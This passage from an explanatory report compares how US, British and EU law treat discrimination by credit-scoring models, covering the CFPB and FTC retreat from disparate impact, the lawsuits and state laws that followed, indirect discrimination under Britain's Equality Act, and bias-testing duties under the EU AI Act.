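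The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, followed on 7 August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the agency commits to bringing no disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the agency also dropped compliance obligations for three companies that had settled with it under the previous administration.

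Opponents of the CFPB's rule have sued twice. On 27 May, two fair housing and lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued in a federal court in Washington, alleging that the bureau exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, and that its acting director was not validly appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and both sides agreed to seek a decision without a trial. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) expects their hardest task to be proving that the rule directly interfered with their core work, which they must do to have the right to sue. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

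#### What an American audit still has to cover

Under the new rule, ECOA itself no longer requires a lender to justify unequal outcomes. An ECOA audit therefore concentrates on intent: why the lender chose each feature, whether anyone picked it as a substitute for a protected characteristic, and whether staff overrode the model more often for some groups. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still test their models with inferred demographics. The CFPB declined because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation, and left courts to decide what evidence proves intent.

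Disparate impact remains part of other laws. The Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders still need to measure gaps, document their business reasons and look for alternatives. The change mainly affects personal, car and credit card loans that fall outside that act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Most loans that lenders base on bank transactions are of these types.

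For those loans, state law now matters most. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may break state law. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. Consumers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute.

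### The case for and against the American changes

The CFPB argues from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The Fair Housing Act also forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on that phrase because it refers to consequences. ECOA has no such phrase. Regulation B's effects test came from committee reports of 1975 and 1976, which Congress did not enact.

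The bureau also argues that the old rule pushed lenders to watch outcomes by race and adjust them, which could itself be discriminatory, and that it discouraged models that might extend credit to more people. The FTC adds that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so enforcers can choose their targets. It calls inferring race from names and addresses "dodgy". The North Carolina voter data do show that inferred labels can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

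NCLC replies that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, its 1971 ruling that established disparate impact in employment, and that Congress wrote ECOA with that ruling in mind. Regulators under both parties read ECOA to cover disparate impact for about 50 years. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two more have assumed so, although the CFPB considers their reasoning thin. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many of those argued that intent is very hard to prove when a model makes the decision.

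The critics have a strong argument about models, because training can give the supermarket feature weight without anyone intending it, so a test of intent misses most proxies. The CFPB accepts that some neutral practices with unequal effects will escape liability and calls this "a choice of Congress". Its concern about racial balancing is fair when a lender uses separate cutoffs or adjusts a model until approval rates match. The concern is a much weaker objection to a rule that a lender should drop a feature if doing so barely reduces accuracy. The savings for lenders may also be small, since those that offer mortgages or operate in states with strict laws still need to run much the same tests.

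The textual argument is separate from the practical objections and harder to settle. If ECOA covers only intentional discrimination, those objections are reasons for Congress to amend it rather than for courts to read it more broadly than its text allows.

### Britain: indirect discrimination

Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination. Under section 19, a lender discriminates indirectly if it applies a practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the lender can't show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants need not explain why a practice disadvantages their group. That helps applicants assessed by a model with thousands of features,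 because they could rarely identify the one responsible.

Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, so most disputes would be about proportionality. An audit should therefore show the size of the gap, how much the feature or model improves predictions, and which less harmful alternatives the lender tried. A lender that never looked for an alternative would struggle to prove that its model was proportionate.

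Direct discrimination by race or sex has no such general defence, which rules out most aware models and separate cutoffs. The act allows proportionate "positive action" to help a group overcome a disadvantage, but a lender relying on that for a lower cutoff would be taking a considerable legal risk. Lenders may, however, use age to assess risk if their information is relevant and comes from a source they can reasonably rely on.

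Similarly, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion or health to monitor equality of treatment, but this permission does not cover decisions about a particular person.

### The European Union: credit scoring as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Anyone who builds such a system must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The builder must also manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. A lender must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

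The act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

Article 10(5) deals with the auditor's problem of missing group data. It allows the builder of a high-risk system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The builder must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, protect the data with safeguards such as pseudonyms, withhold them from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

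Article 10(5) does not permit a lender to score applicants on sensitive data. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, bars such data from creditworthiness assessments. The EU's highest court has held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A feature that counts donations to a mosque would therefore probably be unlawful, whatever its weight in the model. Using ethnicity data to train a model that then scores all applicants by the same rule might qualify as correcting bias, but the lender would need to show that it could not get the same result without the sensitive data.
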